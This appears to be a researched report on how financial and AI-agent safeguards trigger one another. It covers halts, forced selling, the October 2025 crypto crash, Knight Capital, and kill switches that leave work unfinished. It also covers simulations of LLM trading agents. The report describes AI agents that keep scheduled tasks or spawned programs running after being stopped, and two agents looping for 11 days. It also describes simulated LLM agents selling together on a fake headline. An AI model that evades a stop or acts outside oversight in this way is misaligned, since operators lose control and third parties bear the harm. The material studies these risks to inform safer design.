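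One proposed solution is to base halts on volatility instead of price. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024), in *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*, modelled a market in which investors' estimates of the chance of a halt affect the price. They too found that a price threshold attracts the price, and that a volatility threshold reduces the harmful side effects.

The advantage is clearest when the price falls steadily because of genuine bad news. Each fall brings the market closer to a price threshold, even if the market is working well, but brings it closer to a volatility threshold only if prices swing more violently. A rush to sell also raises volatility, so this solves only part of the problem. Chen similarly recommended that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely on the price alone.

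### Forced selling

Many financial safeguards, such as stop-loss orders, protect a firm by selling what it holds. A margin call requires someone trading with borrowed money to provide more collateral, and if they can't, the lender sells their holdings. Some exchanges close the position automatically without a margin call, which they call liquidation. Each of these safeguards acts after the price has moved against a trader, and the resulting sale pushes the price further in the same direction.

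Suppose that selling 100 units lowers the price by 1%, and that each 1% fall forces other traders to sell 50 units. Someone sells 200 units for reasons of their own, and the price falls 2%. This forces others to sell 100 units, which lowers the price by another 1%. That fall forces them to sell 50 more, and so on. In total, traders sell 400 units and the price falls 4%, twice as much as the original sale alone would have caused.

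The outcome depends on how many units each forced sale of one unit causes others to sell. If this ratio is *r* and stays constant, then:

total sales = original sale / (1 − *r*)

The formula works only if *r* is less than 1. Otherwise each round of forced selling is at least as big as the last.

| Units forced onto the market by each 1% fall | Ratio *r* | First three rounds of forced sales | Total sales, including the original 200 | Total price fall |
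|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 40, 8, 2 | 250 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100, 50, 25 | 400 | 4% |
| 80 | 0.8 | 160, 128, 102 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 120 | 1.2 | 240, 288, 346 | Grow until forced sellers run out or new buyers arrive | No fixed limit |

The ratio also depends on the number of buyers. If market makers reach their own loss limits and half the bids disappear, the same sale lowers the price twice as much, so a ratio of 0.5 becomes 1 and forced selling no longer dies out. The lenders' rules and the market makers' limits might each be safe alone, but together they can cause a crash.

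A halt such as CME's stop logic can help here by giving buyers time to arrive between forced sales. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in a simulation that halts prevent large price swings when traders use stop-loss orders. This is partly because the simulated period in which stop-loss orders arrive keeps running during the halt, so fewer of them reach the market. In a real market, many of these orders would still be there when trading resumed.

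The same halt could therefore both reduce forced selling and encourage early selling. Chen and colleagues note in their draft that a tighter threshold may prevent some unnecessary liquidations. Regulators have to decide which risk is greater in a particular market.

Forced selling affects conventional markets as well as crypto. According to BIS economists, leverage and margin calls amplified the market shock of 5 August 2024 (Risk.net, *Triggers of August market 'flare-up' still in place, BIS warns*).

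### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

The largest wave of forced selling on record in crypto took place on 10 October 2025. It mainly involved perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Traders can hold positions much larger than their collateral, up to 125 times as large on some exchanges.

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes how exchanges try to avoid bearing traders' losses. A trader puts up $1,000 as collateral for a $10,000 position that gains if the price rises. A 10% fall would use up the collateral, so the exchange liquidates the position after a 9% fall. If it can sell immediately, the collateral covers the loss. But if there are no buyers until the price is down 12%, the loss is $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

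Exchanges keep insurance funds for such shortfalls, and some have a backstop, a pool of money used to take over positions the market can't absorb. Their last resort is auto-deleveraging. Every futures position that gains from a rise has a matching position that gains from a fall, so when the losing side can't pay, the exchange forcibly closes positions on the winning side. The exchange BitMEX describes this as a way to stop a single large position from draining the insurance fund.

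The immediate trigger that day was an unexpected announcement of 100% tariffs on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell about 10% within minutes and the coin Solana fell 40%, while waiting orders on major exchanges dropped by more than 80%, according to reports collected by the newsletter writer Molly White. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes that crypto has no automatic trading halts like those in stock markets, so the exchanges' liquidation rules kept working as prices fell.

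Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026). SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* refers to about $19.3 billion in "value destroyed", which is misleading because the total counts the full size of each position. Liquidating the $10,000 position in Chitra's example would add $10,000 to the total, although the trader put up only $1,000.

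Falling collateral values made the cascade worse. Garcia Seuma dates its start to 20:50 UTC, when a token that traders used as collateral lost its fixed value. An account gets closer to liquidation when its collateral loses value, even if its position has not changed. The exchange's liquidation rule uses the collateral's price as a reference, so a distorted price on one exchange can force sales that affect every other exchange.

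### How close the forced selling came to a runaway loop

Hyperliquid, a large crypto exchange, publishes a record of every trade and forced sale. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses this record to estimate the ratio *r* for Bitcoin futures there. The ratio was about 0.03 the day before the crash and rose to about 0.2 in the first half hour of the crash. At 0.2, each dollar of forced selling causes another 20 cents, which causes another 4 cents, so the loop soon dies out.

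The backstop helps to explain the low ratio. It took over about 63% of the forced sales after 20:50, so these never reached the order book. In the worst minute, at 21:19, Hyperliquid forced the sale of $641 million in positions, but only $64 million reached the order book. The backstop therefore weakened a loop that another safeguard, forced selling, had created. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without a backstop should have higher ratios, but has not yet tested this.

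The study also gives a second, less convincing estimate of about 0.12. It treats the $644 million of forced sales that reached the order book in the first 30 minutes as the original shock, and only the $89 million that followed as the result of that shock. But liquidation software reacts almost immediately, so the first 30 minutes could already include much of the loop.

A bigger limitation, which Garcia Seuma acknowledges, is that the data come from one exchange. The main estimate is the price fall per dollar of forced sales, multiplied by the dollars of forced sales per unit of price fall. This is roughly the share of the fall that Hyperliquid's own forced sales can explain, at most about a fifth. The tariff news explains some of the rest, but forced selling on other exchanges may too, because arbitrage would have passed its effect on to Hyperliquid's prices.

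Five exchanges that share the same price could each measure a ratio of 0.2 and conclude that their own rules were safe, even though the combined ratio was 1. The evidence rules out a runaway loop within Hyperliquid, but doesn't show how close the whole market came to having one.

### When the exchange closes a hedge

*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports that several exchanges, including Hyperliquid and Binance, used auto-deleveraging at the same time on 10 October. Chitra found that Hyperliquid alone closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes.

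To decide whose position to close, most exchanges score each trader by multiplying their percentage profit by their leverage, which is the size of their position relative to the money behind it. They start with the highest score (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, 2026). For example, a trader with a 40% profit and leverage of 5 scores 2, and one with a 10% profit and leverage of 15 scores 1.5, so the exchange closes the first trader's position completely before it touches the second's.

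The formula leaves out anything the trader owns elsewhere. Suppose a market maker owns $10 million of coins and has hedged them with a futures position that gains if the price falls. The price drops 20%, so the coins lose $2 million and the futures gain $2 million. The exchange then closes the futures position to cover other traders' losses. The market maker keeps the $2 million gain on the futures, but it now has $8 million of coins without a hedge. A further 20% fall would cost it $1.6 million.

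The market maker's own risk limits may now require it to sell the coins or stop quoting. Selling lowers the price directly, and if it stops quoting, other people's sales lower the price more. Either way, more accounts reach their liquidation thresholds, and the exchange may have to close more hedges.

A BitMEX report argued that this happened in October. The Defiant reported that BitMEX called the process the "ADL Feedback Loop" (ADL stands for auto-deleveraging) and said it harmed market makers, the firms that supply liquidity. According to CoinMarketCap's *October Crypto Crash Left Market Makers Holding Coins, BitMEX Reports*, the forced closures left these firms with unhedged coins, and they cut back their trading worldwide in the following months.

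The mechanism is plausible, but BitMEX is not a neutral judge of its rivals. Exchanges also use auto-deleveraging as a last step, after ordinary liquidation has failed, so it is unlikely to have caused the first loss of liquidity. It better explains why market makers were slow to return.

Traders did not always lose when an exchange closed their positions. Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis by Jia and others which found that closing bets on a price fall often turned out profitable, because it happened near the lowest price. A market maker with unhedged coins would also have gained by keeping them as prices recovered. But nobody knew at the time that prices would recover, and a firm that followed its risk limits might have sold near the bottom.

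Exchanges could make this kind of interaction less likely by closing fewer positions, or only part of each. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid closed roughly $650 million more than it needed to. This figure is uncertain because Chitra models exchanges as taking a share of winning traders' profits, whereas real exchanges close positions. Campbell and colleagues, who model the closing of positions directly, found that Hyperliquid tended to close whole accounts with little regard for their leverage. They propose reducing positions gradually, starting with the most leveraged traders. For traders who hold several assets, their method also accounts for hedges on the same exchange, but an exchange would need outside information to recognise a hedge held on another platform.

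Liquidation rules can also cause forced selling when nothing has happened to the asset. In July 2026, a Hyperliquid contract that tracks shares in the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix liquidated $59 million of positions in minutes, according to Allium's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes*. Trade.xyz, the platform involved, promised to cover losses from the "anomalous" part of the price move and said it would review how it forms prices, including its assumptions about other venues.

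### Which of these needs AI agents that look ahead

Forced selling doesn't require anyone to anticipate a safeguard, or even to be awake. Hyperliquid's liquidation software needed only a price and a threshold to trigger sales. *How a Harvard grad helped make Hyperliquid the biggest new player* (Weiss and Schwartz, 2026) reports that an alarm woke the company's co-founder, Jeff Yan, at about 5 a.m. on the morning of the crash.

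Simple AI agents could therefore cause the same loop if their safeguards sell assets, cancel orders or otherwise change what other agents measure. Better forecasting might not help much. Garcia Seuma looked for warning signs before seven crypto crashes and found none reliable enough to predict a particular crash.

The magnet effect depends on agents that look ahead. They need some idea of where the threshold is, something to lose if the safeguard takes effect, and enough time to act first. An AI agent that can read a marketplace's terms could meet all three conditions. Suppose the terms require the marketplace to freeze withdrawals if its reserves fall below $10 million. As the reserves approach that level, each agent has a reason to withdraw its owner's money early, and their withdrawals trigger the freeze.

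The marketplace could keep the threshold secret, but agents might work it out from earlier freezes, and other firms would find it harder to check whether their safeguards conflict with it. Clapham's results suggest that a short pause during which agents can still submit requests would work better, because agents would lose little by waiting.

The difference also affects how firms should test their agents. A simulation of agents with fixed rules can show forced selling if it includes the agents' holdings and thresholds. It would not show the rush before a freeze unless the simulated agents could learn about the threshold and change their plans.

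## Kill switches that leave work unfinished

A kill switch stops a system even if it is in the middle of a task. At that moment, a trading program may have orders waiting on ten exchanges, shares it was about to sell, and a client's order half complete. Someone else then has to deal with this unfinished work.

In trading, a kill switch can block new orders before they leave the firm, cancel orders already waiting in an order book, or cut the firm's connection to an exchange. Cutting the connection alone is risky because orders already at the exchange may still trade while the firm gets no reports of them.

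Whichever it does, the firm keeps its open positions (whatever it owns or owes), and their value keeps changing with the market. The firm may have bought some of them just before the trade that would have hedged them. The client also needs another broker to finish the order, and a dealer who expected to sell to the firm needs another buyer.

### Rules that require a switch

*Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's rules for algorithmic trading firms, explicitly requires a kill switch. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients' orders, at any or all venues. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one faulty program's orders without cancelling the rest.

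The European Commission requires a broker that lets clients trade directly under the broker's trading code to monitor their orders and have systems that can automatically block or cancel them. Exchanges also need a kill switch. The Commission's rules for venues require an exchange to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

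The US market access rule makes each broker responsible for its own risk controls and concentrates on stopping bad orders before they reach the market. A broker's systems must enforce credit and capital limits and reject orders that look like errors or duplicates, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, which agreed to pay $12 million. It criticised Knight for, among other things, giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

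### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was a large US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what happened:

| Date or time | Event |
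|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the router's servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages, and a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
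| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without keeping count |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading |

The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the seven updated servers the setting worked as Knight intended, but on the eighth it switched on the old function. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven updated servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

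The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. By the time it stopped, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. These unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. They collected in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in less than a second at that pace. The limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on a person to watch it and did not display the limits.

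If an automatic switch had stopped the router after one minute, Knight would have had roughly $150 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

Other traders would have benefited too. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, and Knight accounted for more than half the trading in them. Moves that large could push other firms towards their loss limits, so a missing safeguard at one firm can trigger safeguards at others, as a badly timed one can.

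The case particularly supports a narrow switch. The router usually handled 1% or a little more of US share trading, so disconnecting it would have disrupted far less legitimate business than disconnecting all of Knight.

### A hedge with only one side

At Knight, the unfinished work was trivial compared with the harm from continuing. But stopping a firm in the middle of a hedged trade can do more harm than letting it continue.

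Suppose an arbitrage firm notices that an ETF costs slightly less than the futures on the same index. It plans to buy $50 million of the ETF and sell $50 million of the futures, for a profit of about $25,000 whichever way the market moves. The firm's kill switch triggers after the purchase and cancels the futures order. The market then falls 2%, and the firm loses $1 million, 40 times the profit it expected.

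The firm had put up $1.5 million of collateral with its broker, which sells a client's position if less than $800,000 remains. Only $500,000 is left, so the broker sells the whole $50 million of the ETF, and the price falls another 1%. A market maker that owns $20 million of the same ETF stops quoting once it has lost $500,000. The 2% fall cost it $400,000, which was within its limit, but the broker's sale increases its loss to nearly $600,000, so it stops quoting.

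| When the arbitrage firm's switch acts | Arbitrage firm's result after the 2% fall | Does the broker sell? | Market maker's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it buys the ETF | Nothing gained or lost | No | $400,000, still quoting |
| Between the two trades | $1 million loss, before the forced sale | Yes | Nearly $600,000, stops quoting |
| After it sells the futures | About $25,000 profit | No | $400,000, still quoting |

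The same switch would be harmless if it fired a second earlier or a second later. When it fires partway through the work, it leaves a firm that had almost no exposure to the market with $50 million of exposure. The broker's and market maker's safeguards then cause the rest of the damage.

In this example, we assume the broker counts gains on the futures as well as losses on the ETF, and sells immediately. A real broker might first ask for more collateral. The market could also have risen 2%, and the firm would have made $1 million by luck. The firm's staff could sell the futures by hand if the switch allows it. A switch that blocks every order also blocks the hedge, so firms need a way to let through orders that reduce their risk.

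Documented cases of one firm's kill switch tripping its partners' limits are hard to find. The nearest parallel is the crypto crash of October 2025, when exchanges closed market makers' futures positions and reportedly left them with unhedged coins. The exchanges' rules triggered those closures, not the market makers' own kill switches.

### Agents stopped in the middle of a task

Many AI agents' tasks resemble the hedged trade in that some steps make sense only if others follow. Suppose a company's agent is buying 20 laptops. It reserves them with a supplier, pays, books a courier, and gives the delivery date to another firm's agent, which is arranging for a technician to set them up. If the company stops its agent right after the payment, it will have paid for the laptops without booking a courier to deliver them.

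*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) calls such leftovers "unintended execution side effects" and counts an agent's run as reliable only if it leaves none, whatever the outcome. This standard is demanding because it requires a plan for every point at which the agent might stop.

Reservations left open by a kill switch can cause trouble for third parties. Suppose a supplier suspends all AI buyers when more than half its stock has been on hold without payment for over five minutes, because that can be a sign of hoarding. Agents normally pay within a minute. But if one company pulls its kill switch while its agents have 60% of the stock on hold, those agents can't pay for the stock or release it, and five minutes later the supplier locks out every other company's agents as well.

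Shared databases can have the same problem with locks, which prevent other programs from changing a record while one program is using it. The usual remedy is to make reservations and locks expire. If the supplier's reservations expired after three minutes, the supplier would not suspend anyone. But a short time limit also takes the goods away from an agent that is working properly and is just slow.

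Meanwhile, the other firm's agent is waiting for a delivery date. It may be keeping a technician's afternoon free that other customers then cannot book, so the delay can affect people who have never dealt with the stopped agent. A time limit on waiting would stop the delay from spreading, as long as the waiting agent cancels its own bookings when the limit is reached.

Stopping an agent may not stop its work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, notes that an agent may already have passed tasks to other agents, scheduled future actions or started programs that run independently. A stop can also trigger new activity. In one of Lu's examples, a program starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops, so the operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. Lu is writing about tests of AI systems, but companies commonly use the same kind of signal to restart software that has crashed.

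An automatic restart can do more damage than the stop. If the backup system restores the laptop-buying agent to a state saved before the payment, the agent may pay again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the action did not happen, that repeating it has no further effect, or that the receiver will discard duplicates. A unique number on each payment would let the supplier's bank recognise the second request as a duplicate.

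Restoring an old state can also bring back permissions that the owner has since withdrawn. Knight's staff had a similar problem when they removed the new code, because customers' orders still carried the setting that revived the old function. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if everything that interacts with it still works with it.

### Ways to stop an agent

An operator can stop an agent immediately, let it continue to a safe point, or keep it running with fewer powers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build a range of responses, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination.

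| Way of stopping | What the agent may still do | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | Nothing | A control outside the agent, a record of all the work it has started, and people or software to deal with what remains | Unfinished work harms others |
| Stop at a safe point | Finish or undo the current task | Known safe points, an agent that can still follow its steps, and a deadline | Harm continues in the meantime |
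| Reduced operation | A short list of actions, such as completing deliveries or closing positions | Limits on each kind of action, and a replacement for the work the agent no longer does | The remaining powers may be the faulty ones |

An agent can stop safely only at a point where nobody is left with an obligation that depends on the next step. Finding such a point is harder than stopping between two actions. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026), a blog post with sample code, the agent checks an external switch before every action. This avoids interrupting a payment halfway, but the agent could still stop after making the payment and before booking the courier. Only someone who understands the whole task can identify the safe points.

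An agent that has passed one safe point and cannot reach the next may be able to go back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that returns the agent to a saved state and takes a compensating action, such as a refund, for each completed step that affected the outside world. Of the paper's six ways to intervene, rollback needs the most support from the software around the agent.

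Undoing an agent's work also depends on other companies. A supplier may refuse a refund, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that compensation can itself fail. *Robust Agent Compensation* warns that the order of the steps matters too. For example, an agent that cancels its account with the supplier before asking for the refund may no longer be able to ask. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. It says this may be the firm using the agent, the platform provider, or both.

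A rough calculation can help an operator choose between stopping now and waiting for a safe point. Waiting is better when:

harm per minute × minutes to the safe point < damage from unfinished work

Knight lost about $10 million on average for each minute its router ran, and stopping it would have left 212 small customer orders unfinished, so it should have stopped at once. The arbitrage firm needed only one more second to sell its futures. Even if its program had been losing money as fast as Knight's, that second would have cost about $170,000, while a 2% fall without the hedge could cost $1 million. The firm would also have to consider how likely such a fall was.

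A firm that makes this calculation for itself will probably leave out the damage to others. In the example, the arbitrage firm has no reason to count the market maker's losses and may not know that the market maker exists. Firms acting alone will therefore tend to choose immediate stops too often.

Kill switches that wait for a safe point can also wait too long, because a faulty system may never reach one. Knight's router could not detect when an order was complete, so an instruction to finish the current orders and then stop would have let it run indefinitely. A stop at a safe point needs a deadline, after which a separate control stops the system immediately. Lu similarly argues that in an emergency the operator should stop the agent first and then check what is still running.

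The law gives firms little help with these choices. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems and bring them "to a halt in a safe state". But Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that the requirement is seldom detailed enough to settle what a safe state is. Of the 40 AI governance documents Perez surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to restart.

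Older industries have faced the same difficulty. Perez notes that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others, so operators in a central control room also have to coordinate across the network. Stopping an AI agent that trades with other firms' agents requires both kinds of planning, but there is usually no equivalent of the control room.

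### Whether authorities could switch off AI in finance

The problem is harder when many firms rely on the system. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, considered a proposal for authorities to suspend dangerous AI the way exchanges suspend trading in a flash crash. They suspected this would be less workable than the authorities think, because it might be unclear how the financial system would function without a key AI system.

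Danielsson (2025) made the point more strongly in *AI and financial stability*, a lecture for a banking supervision conference. He argued that AI systems "cannot simply be turned off" because other systems depend on them, many of them interact across institutions, and a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents.

The comparison with trading halts is a good one. Most investors can put off a trade for 15 minutes, but if a bank uses AI to approve payments and manage its cash, other firms need that work done the same day. Switching off the AI would leave them without money they were expecting, and their own limits on cash or credit might then stop them from paying others. The argument is plausible, but neither the column nor the lecture gives an example of such a shutdown or estimates the damage.

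The main objection to a slow or hesitant stop is that it lets harm continue. Danielsson and Uthemann's own work supports this. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), they predict that AI could compress a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours, and that the crisis may do major damage before authorities respond. A careful shutdown that takes an afternoon would be too slow in such a crisis.

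They would prefer central banks to lend automatically when markets pass preset triggers. This would keep the system running instead of stopping it, and could help if sound firms are selling because they are short of cash. If a firm's program is faulty, as Knight's was, lending would not fix the program and would give the firm more money to lose.

Stopping too late is also a common failure, at least outside finance. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Two language models classified the incidents, which range from deepfakes to vehicle accidents, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a faster stop would have helped in a bank. Hemingway retells a case in which two agents reportedly messaged each other in a loop for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed.

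On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Perez, the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. The case is a weak test of Danielsson's argument, because Fable 5 had been public for just three days and few firms could have come to depend on it. But it shows why records matter, because an operator who can't tell which users or tasks a stop should cover has to stop them all. Lu gives the same warning about incomplete records of an agent's work.

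Danielsson's objection is therefore strongest for AI that does essential work and has no replacement. Where a service must continue, Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. For a bank, that might be an older program or staff who can approve the most urgent payments. Regulators could test such a replacement by asking banks to run without a particular AI system for an hour on a quiet day. The test would have to include each bank's trading partners, because the bank's own systems might keep working while its partners waited for payments.

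## What experiments and models show about AI agents

The most direct evidence that one AI agent's safeguard can trigger another's comes from a simulated market. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, gave hundreds of simulated trading agents the same stop-loss rule. When some agents sold, the price fell far enough to trigger the rule for others, and the market usually collapsed. Much of the other evidence concerns only parts of this process, such as agents reacting alike or protecting themselves at one another's expense.

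Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) refers to recent incidents that illustrate how hard AI agents are to control, individually and in groups. Controlling agents is a much broader problem than safeguards triggering one another.

### Stop-losses that set off other stop-losses

To measure how AI models trade, Wang and Saxena showed three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) 108 snapshots of a share's recent prices, with a position of 300 shares and sometimes a news headline, and asked for an order. They then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that bought and sold as often as the real models had. Each agent managed 300 shares and decided every four minutes, about as long as one popular trading-agent program takes to decide.

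The share in this market is always worth $100, and value traders buy whenever the price is below that. In calm conditions, an agent selling its 300 shares lowers the price by about 12 cents. After a volatile minute, the same sale can lower it by up to 60 cents.

The researchers tested three shocks: a fake headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. Without any agents, the larger sale lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash.

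When agents had a stop-loss that sold their shares after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half. In a volatile market, five agents that sell in the same second can lower the price by $3, which is enough to trigger the stop-loss of any agent that bought at $100. At $97, the value traders buy only 240 shares per second, fewer than a single agent sells, so each round of forced sales is larger than the last.

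A different loss limit, also set at 3%, had nearly the opposite effect because it halted the agent's trading rather than selling its shares. Wang and Saxena also tested a freeze, which blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the language model. The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 agents that trade like DeepSeek.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
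|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Pause by the exchange | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss limit that stops trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Stop-loss sales went through even during a freeze, and with both safeguards in place the largest shock ended in a collapse in all 150 runs. A firm that tested the freeze alone would have concluded that its agents were well protected.

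The exchange's trading pause, a copy of the five-minute US pause for single shares, never started after the fake headline in any of 300 runs. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average price that sets the allowed band fell along with the current price. During the largest shock, the pause started about twice per run and made the fall smaller.

These results are good evidence that the loop can happen, but they don't show how likely it is. Every agent had the same threshold and number of shares, whereas real firms' limits differ. The stop-loss acts without input from a language model, so the collapse does not depend on AI.

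A more serious limitation is that the value traders never reach a limit of their own and never leave, which makes stopping agents look safer than it might be. If AI agents supplied most of the bids, freezing them all at once would remove the buyers, as the firms' withdrawals did in 2010. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

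The simulation shows a hint of this problem. The agents that trade like Gemini often buy after the price falls, and their own trades move it enough to trigger the freeze. In an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 of these agents an average of 2.4 times.

### Agents that sell together

Safeguards are more likely to act together if agents trade alike. The fake headline, which claimed that regulators were investigating the company's accounts, made DeepSeek and Gemini sell every time and Luna 77% of the time. When they sold, they almost always sold the whole position.

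The headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300. An attacker could profit from this without hacking any agents, by selling borrowed shares, posting the headline, and buying the shares back after the agents had driven the price down.

Real hoaxes had similar effects. All three models sold when shown a fake press release that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 2000. Another test used a false tweet posted from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the tweet referred to "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognised the original event rather than learned to detect false reports in general.

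Using a mixture of models barely helped prevent the crash. With 200 agents divided equally among the three models, the headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs. Giving the agents five different investing styles reduced this to 4%, but with 400 agents the market still crashed in every run.

With 400 agents, the most effective change was to vary the timing of their decisions. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, only 13% of runs crashed, but with 600 agents 97% did. A circuit breaker for agent markets could put agents back on the same schedule and create a new rush if it let them all resume at the same moment.

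Wang and Saxena's review of earlier research includes two other signs of herding. Ross and others found that AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced a share together, and that more capable models acted more alike. In another study, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

### Self-protection that brings down a bank

Agents can also cause a collapse by responding sensibly to one another. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested this with FRAIL, a set of three financial simulations in which language models decide whether to keep their money in a shared venture. The agents had no automatic safeguards, and each decided for itself when to withdraw.

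In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to stay or withdraw. The average depositor has one unit of money in the bank. Those who withdraw get their money back, and those who stay until the end get 1.114 units if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so it has to sell long-term assets at a discount to pay most withdrawals.

With these numbers, the bank can pay eight average depositors and still pay the rest everything it owes them, but a ninth withdrawal makes it insolvent. The remaining six would then get about 0.82 units each. A depositor who stays gains 11% if the bank survives and loses about 18% if it fails in this way. Anyone who thinks the chance of failure is above roughly 40% does better by withdrawing, even though all 15 would be better off if everyone stayed.

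In the debt simulation, eight lenders have made loans to one borrower that come due at different times. Each lender can demand repayment or extend the loan. Early repayments force the borrower to sell assets cheaply, which leaves less for the lenders whose loans come due later. In the crowdfunding simulation, a project needs money from 14 of 15 backers, and each backer loses a little interest while waiting for the others.

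Fu and colleagues ran each simulation five times with each of seven models, using the same model for every agent in a run. They did not instruct any agent to cause trouble. When the agents had no way to coordinate, 77% of the bank simulations and 83% of the debt simulations ended in failure. Of the 29 debt failures, 26 came before the borrower's first assets had matured. Crowdfunding failed in only 23% of runs, probably because a backer who waits does not damage the project for everyone else.

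The researchers then tried three ways for agents to promise to stay:

- The bank, borrower or project founder pays agents for a binding promise.
- The same party asks for promises without paying, and agents can leave after giving one round's notice.
- The agents form their own coalition, whose members must give notice before they leave and cannot rejoin.

| Successful runs out of 35 | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Agents' own coalition |
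|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Debt | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Crowdfunding | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

All three helped overall, but their effects differed greatly between models. In the bank-run simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 failed all five runs without the coalition and succeeded in all five with it, while GPT-5.6 Terra failed all five either way. DeepSeek's model never failed the bank-run simulation, even without promises. It failed every run of the debt simulation when the agents couldn't form a coalition, but succeeded in four of five when they could.

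A firm therefore cannot assume that a remedy tested on one model will work on another, or that a model that is steady in one situation will be steady in another. But with only five runs, a model that failed every time could still have a true success rate of 40%.

Early promises seem to have mattered most. When agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Paid promises worked less well in the bank run, partly because the bank owed the payments on top of its deposits and so made few offers.

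Part of the improvement comes directly from locking in deposits. If about 6.5 of the 15 units cannot be withdrawn, and the bank has not promised extra payments, it stays solvent even if all the other depositors withdraw. The coalition locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round. But depositors outside the coalition also reported a lower chance of withdrawing, which stayed near 20% instead of rising towards 53% as it did in the simulations without promises.

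Two features of the experiment may exaggerate how often agents run. First, each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and software then used that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. If every depositor reported a probability of only 10% in each round, about 11 of the 15 would withdraw within 12 rounds and the bank would fail. Second, the instructions included a warning that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk", which may have encouraged depositors to withdraw when others did.

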